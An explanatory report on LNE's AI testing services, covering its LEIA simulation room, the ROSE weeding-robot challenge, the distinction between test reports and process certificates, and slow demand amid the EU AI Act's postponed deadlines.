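How much simulation to accept was a central question in PRISSMA, the French project on approving AI-driven vehicles. LNE led three of the project's eight work packages. One was to define a general protocol for evaluating how the vehicles function. Another was to determine how large a part simulation should play in approval and how to certify the quality of simulated tests. The third dealt with which track and test-bench tests to include.

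In this plan, simulation was one part of the evidence, and the simulator itself needed checking. This is more cautious than LNE's advertising for LEIA. LNE's service page doesn't give the share of simulated tests that an approval authority would accept, so manufacturers can't use it to work out how many physical tests they will still have to pay for.

LNE planned to develop the necessary equipment, including LEIA's, in 2022 and run the tests in 2023, but Immersion, LEIA's projection room, did not open until May 2024. The project's 2023 comparison of real and simulated fog tests is the closest LNE has come to the validation LEIA needs, but it predates the room and so can't validate it.

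LNE has since based some of its simulations more closely on real scenes. In ULTIMATE, a European project on AI for industry that ended in 2025, its researchers built virtual tests for a robot working beside a person and for another sorting objects alone. LNE's *Rapport recherche 2025* explains that they used videos of a real situation to make a digital copy of it. They could then vary the colour and direction of the light, or the operator's appearance and gestures. Starting from a real scene makes the simulator less likely to leave out something important. But to find out whether the copy is good enough, they would have to check that the robot behaves the same way in the copy as in the real scene, and LNE's account of the project doesn't describe such a check.

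LNE does not appear to have published any comparison between a system's results in LEIA and its later performance in the field. Neither its service page nor the account of LEIA in its activity report for 2025 includes one. Client confidentiality may explain part of this, since a company has little reason to publish its robot's failures.

LNE could make a first comparison without using a client's product or waiting for Action. It could buy a small delivery robot, have a dummy pedestrian slide out from behind a van in the car park at Trappes, and reproduce the scene in Immersion. Stopping distance would be a better measure than success or failure, because it needs fewer runs. If the robot's stopping distance has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, LNE could measure the average difference to within about 2.5 centimetres with 30 runs in each place.

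## Who uses LEIA, what they receive and what a test result certifies

LNE was testing robots long before Immersion opened, and its fullest published account of how it does so covers the ROSE challenge for weeding robots. The challenge ran from 2018 to 2021 at Montoldre in central France, on a four-hectare field at a site of INRAE, the national institute for agricultural research. Three ministries and the French research funding agency launched it to support a plan to halve pesticide use. Four teams entered robots that had to clear the weeds growing among the crop plants, in a strip 10 centimetres wide along the row. *Validation de méthodologies d’évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (Regnier, Avrin and colleagues, 2021) explains how LNE and INRAE judged the robots.

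### From a field of weeds to a score

The organisers and the teams spent the first six months agreeing on the plots, the metrics and the file formats. They divided weeding into three tasks: finding the plants, destroying the weeds, and doing the whole job unaided. They then ran two trial campaigns to check the test procedure before the three campaigns whose results counted.

For the first task, each robot drove along the same rows of maize and beans, which the organisers had sown with four species of weed. It took at least five pictures per metre, and its software outlined each plant and labelled it as crop or weed. Human annotators then did the same for a random sample of 250 pictures. LNE's DIANNE software first drew rough outlines for the annotators to correct. Two people separately annotated a tenth of the pictures so the organisers could check how well the annotators agreed.

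A program paired the robot's outlines with the human ones and counted the errors:

error rate = (missed plants + false detections + 2 × wrong labels) / plants marked by the annotators.

If the annotators marked 200 plants, and the robot missed 10, detected 6 that weren't there and mislabelled 12, its error rate would be (10 + 6 + 2 × 12) / 200, or 20 per cent, although it missed or mislabelled only 11 per cent of the plants. A robot that found every plant but mislabelled them all would have an error rate of 200 per cent.

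The formula also penalizes mistaking a weed for a bean plant as much as mistaking a bean plant for a weed. A farmer might weigh these mistakes differently, because the first leaves a weed standing and the second could destroy part of the crop. LNE reports separate results for crops and weeds, and a buyer would need those as well as the overall rate.

For the second task, the organisers placed coloured plastic discs at the foot of the plants, yellow for weeds and blue for crops. The discs let them measure how well a robot's weeding tool worked even if the robot was poor at recognising plants. Two people independently counted the plants before and after, and a third stepped in if their counts differed by more than 10 per cent. The scores were the percentage of weeds destroyed and the percentage of crop plants spared.

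In the third task, which had no discs, each robot had to find the weeds, decide which ones it could safely attack, and remove them along a 23-metre stretch. In 2020 the organisers also began to measure each robot's speed, energy use and need for human help.

Comparing the tasks helps locate a fault. If a robot destroyed 90 per cent of the marked weeds but only 60 per cent of the unmarked ones, its tool would be fine and the problem would lie in its detection or decisions.

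ROSE also shows why LNE wanted a laboratory where it could control the conditions. The pandemic delayed the 2020 campaign from early summer to October, and the different weather made the results harder to interpret. The organisers could measure the light, wind and soil moisture, but they couldn't keep them constant. BipBip, a mechanical weeding system, eventually won, according to *Challenge Rose-BipBip*, a notice from LaBRI, one of the laboratories that developed the system.

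### Tests on data alone

In METRICS, a European project that LNE coordinated, other teams could remotely run their own software on the ROSE pictures after the robots had left the field.

LNE now sells tests of this kind. AgrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Data* describes a facility made up of software and powerful computers, with no space for a robot. LNE draws up an evaluation plan, lists factors that might affect the system, and looks for the scenarios in which the system performs worst. The main software, MATICS, began as a tool for evaluating language processing, and LNE adapted it to score the weeding robots.

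AgrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets* offers the service remotely, so the client doesn't have to travel to Trappes. After several technical meetings to settle the data and the procedure, LNE runs the evaluation and delivers a report with scores and a written analysis.

Jourdain told DirectIndustry that LNE usually acquires new test data even when the client supplies some, because a supplier's choice of data may be biased. This is expensive. Confidentiality rules restrict access to medical records, and data from publicly funded projects may be out of date within six months.

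LNE can test a system as a black box, without the client's code. In a grey-box test, the client explains the steps between input and output, such as how the system processes an image before making a decision. This helps LNE locate errors more precisely. Jourdain said that LNE would diagnose a problem but not prescribe a solution, because it must remain impartial.

### Who the clients are and what they pay

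Jourdain described two kinds of client. Some sell AI and want a trusted third party's evaluation as a competitive advantage. Others plan to buy AI and want to compare products. LNE built the new platforms mainly for start-ups and small firms, since a large carmaker can afford its own simulator.

LNE's service page says it has evaluated products such as video surveillance, air traffic management, voice assistants and medical devices. For the robot platforms, the page lists typical devices, including drones, smart cameras and personal assistance robots, but no clients. AgrifoodTEF adds civil and military "intervention robots", which go into dangerous places. It is therefore hard to tell from LNE's publicity who has used Immersion.

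Small firms can get a discount through the EU's four TEF networks. LNE coordinates the French partners in all but the manufacturing network, and has been developing virtual settings for health, smart cities and agri-food, including hospitals, retirement homes, fields and vineyards. A client whose machine doesn't fit into Immersion may find another site in the same network. For example, a flyer for the smart-cities network lists Immersion alongside a test centre for automated vehicles (IRT SystemX, 2024).

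To qualify, a company must be a privately owned start-up or small or medium-sized firm in the EU and have a prototype at technology readiness level 6 to 8, according to LNE's page on the programme. On this nine-point scale, level 6 means the developers have demonstrated the technology in a relevant environment, and level 8 means the system is complete and qualified.

| Term | Published figure |
|---|---|
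| Duration of a physical evaluation | 3 to 12 months |
| Discount for small firms, as stated in May 2024 | About 20 to 40 per cent |
| Discount on LNE's current pages | "Attractive", with no percentage |
| List price | None |

AgrifoodTEF gives the duration, which depends on the system's complexity and the number of parameters the client wants to test. The discount of 20 to 40 per cent comes from Jourdain, who said a firm could keep it for up to three years of testing. He would not quote a price, but said that tests in Immersion wouldn't cost much more than a standard test on a vibration rig. LNE has neither confirmed nor withdrawn the discount on its current pages, so a company would have to ask for a quote.

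### A test report is not a certificate

A performance test shows how well one version of a system did certain tasks under certain conditions. The client has a large say in choosing the tasks and conditions. Jourdain said in 2024 that LNE couldn't insist on testing for safety, because the law didn't require it. Clients typically wanted to know whether their AI was effective and productive, and often overlooked ethical concerns.

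A robot could therefore receive an excellent report that doesn't cover whether it might hurt someone. LNE's service page presents LEIA as a way to secure the use of an AI system and "ensure its ethical nature", but LEIA can do this only if the client asks for the relevant tests and somebody has defined the criteria. Jourdain gave the example of software that selects CVs. If European lawmakers decided that it must not discriminate by country of birth, LNE could test for that.

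LNE's certificate for AI development, launched in July 2021, is a different service. An LNE working group spent a year preparing it, and ActuIA names Orange, Thales and Michelin among the companies that took part. The start-up Axionable received the first certificate. Auditors examine how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its machine-learning systems. They check, for example, that the company trains and tests a system on different data. They return after 12 and 24 months, and the company must renew the certificate after three years.

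Delaborde (2023) states in *AI Processes Certification* that the scheme is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". According to Jourdain, the certificate doesn't imply that the AI is effective, safe or ethical.

LNE's marketing blurs this distinction. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification*, a page about a separate certificate for how an organisation manages AI, credits the process certificate with "reliably demonstrating" levels of performance, robustness and ethics. AgrifoodTEF's page on dataset tests mentions LNE's "certification", although the client receives a report. In a testimonial on LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, a manager at the road builder Colas also blurs the distinction by referring to certifying the company's Infracare "solution". Two managers at the bank Crédit Agricole more accurately refer to a certified project method.

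Delaborde's outline of the scheme lists "validation of test environments" among the points auditors examine, so LNE asks its certified clients for a kind of validation that it hasn't published for Immersion.

The third kind of approval is legal. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its maker must show that it meets the requirements of the AI Act. Depending on the system, the maker carries out this assessment itself or goes to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products against EU law. LNE says that its reports can document a system's robustness and make validation by a notified body easier. The reports serve as evidence, but the notified body still makes the decision.

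| | Performance test | LNE process certificate | AI Act conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One version of a system | A company's working methods | A high-risk system and its documentation |
| Who sets the scope | The client, with LNE | LNE's certification standard | EU law |
| Outcome | A report with scores | A three-year certificate | The maker may sell the system in the EU |

A maker of medical robots could have LNE test a robot's AI and have GMED, a wholly owned LNE subsidiary that certifies medical devices, assess the product. A good result from LNE would not oblige GMED to approve the robot.

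### Language models and work for the state

Much of LNE's recent AI work does not involve robots. LNE shares the technical work of INESIA, the national AI evaluation institute, with the national cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital regulation and Inria. Two government departments direct INESIA, which has no legal identity of its own. LNE's activity report for 2025 describes a public leaderboard, produced under INESIA, that compares language models on how well they suit the French language and culture. It also describes an international INESIA study of how evaluations of language models differ across ten languages.

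These tests resemble LEIA Data more than Immersion. Testers send a model written questions and score its answers, and they can run thousands of questions at once on ordinary servers. Deciding what counts as a good answer is often the hard part. Testers can easily tell whether a delivery robot has hit a pedestrian, but two French speakers may well disagree about whether a reply suits French culture.

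LNE's partnership with Inria has a similar emphasis. LNE's *AI* (2024), an announcement from the week after Immersion's inauguration, sets out three aims. Two concern general-purpose models: researching how to evaluate them and running a recurring international campaign to measure their performance. LEIA fits the other aim, which is to develop tests and provide test facilities, with priority for systems covered by the AI Act. In September 2026 Inria launched a 13.5-million-euro research programme on AI evaluation. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) describes no role for LNE in the programme.

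### Slow demand, and a law that keeps moving

LNE advertises more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. The figure covers its AI work since 2008, including language and image processing, and most of that period was before LEIA.

The figure has also risen surprisingly fast, from more than 950 systems in May 2023, according to Delaborde, to more than 1,500 evaluations in February 2025 (LNE, 2025). That is an increase of roughly 300 a year, compared with about 60 a year before. Immersion can't explain this, because it had been open for only nine months by then and a physical evaluation takes at least three months. LNE may have run many more software tests, or it may have changed what it counts. One system can go through several evaluations, so four ROSE teams in five campaigns could count as 4 systems or 20 evaluations.

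The inspectors De Mercey and Pillet report that LNE's research on AI evaluation brought in 1.153 million euros in 2024 from 19 study contracts, about 12 per cent more than in 2023. Commercial AI work slowed that year because public contracts ended and LNE could not replace them. LNE acknowledged to the inspectors that the commercial business had not materialised, and said that most of its requests came from public authorities. It was reviewing its strategy and planned to look for more clients for Immersion.

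Immersion had been open for less than eight months by the end of 2024, so these results are early. The laboratory's 2025 report doesn't give a newer figure for AI. LNE's director general, Thomas Grenon, attributes much of that year's growth to measurement work for the nuclear, defence and aerospace industries.

De Mercey and Pillet blame part of the weak demand on the AI Act, which had left companies, especially small ones, uncertain about what they would have to do. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 has since postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The December 2027 deadline applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification. The August 2028 deadline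 applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would normally include a medical robot.

The postponement probably hurts LEIA in the short term, because start-ups with little money have less reason to pay for tests. But it also gives companies firm dates to plan around. If an evaluation takes a year, the maker of a medical robot would need to start by August 2027 to have the report in time. Orders could therefore pick up during 2027. However, the Act doesn't oblige anyone to use LNE, and a maker whose product isn't high-risk can still decide not to test.

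AgrifoodTEF offers its special prices only for the life of the project, from 2023 to 2027. Unless the EU extends the funding, a small firm that waits until the law requires testing may have to pay the full price.
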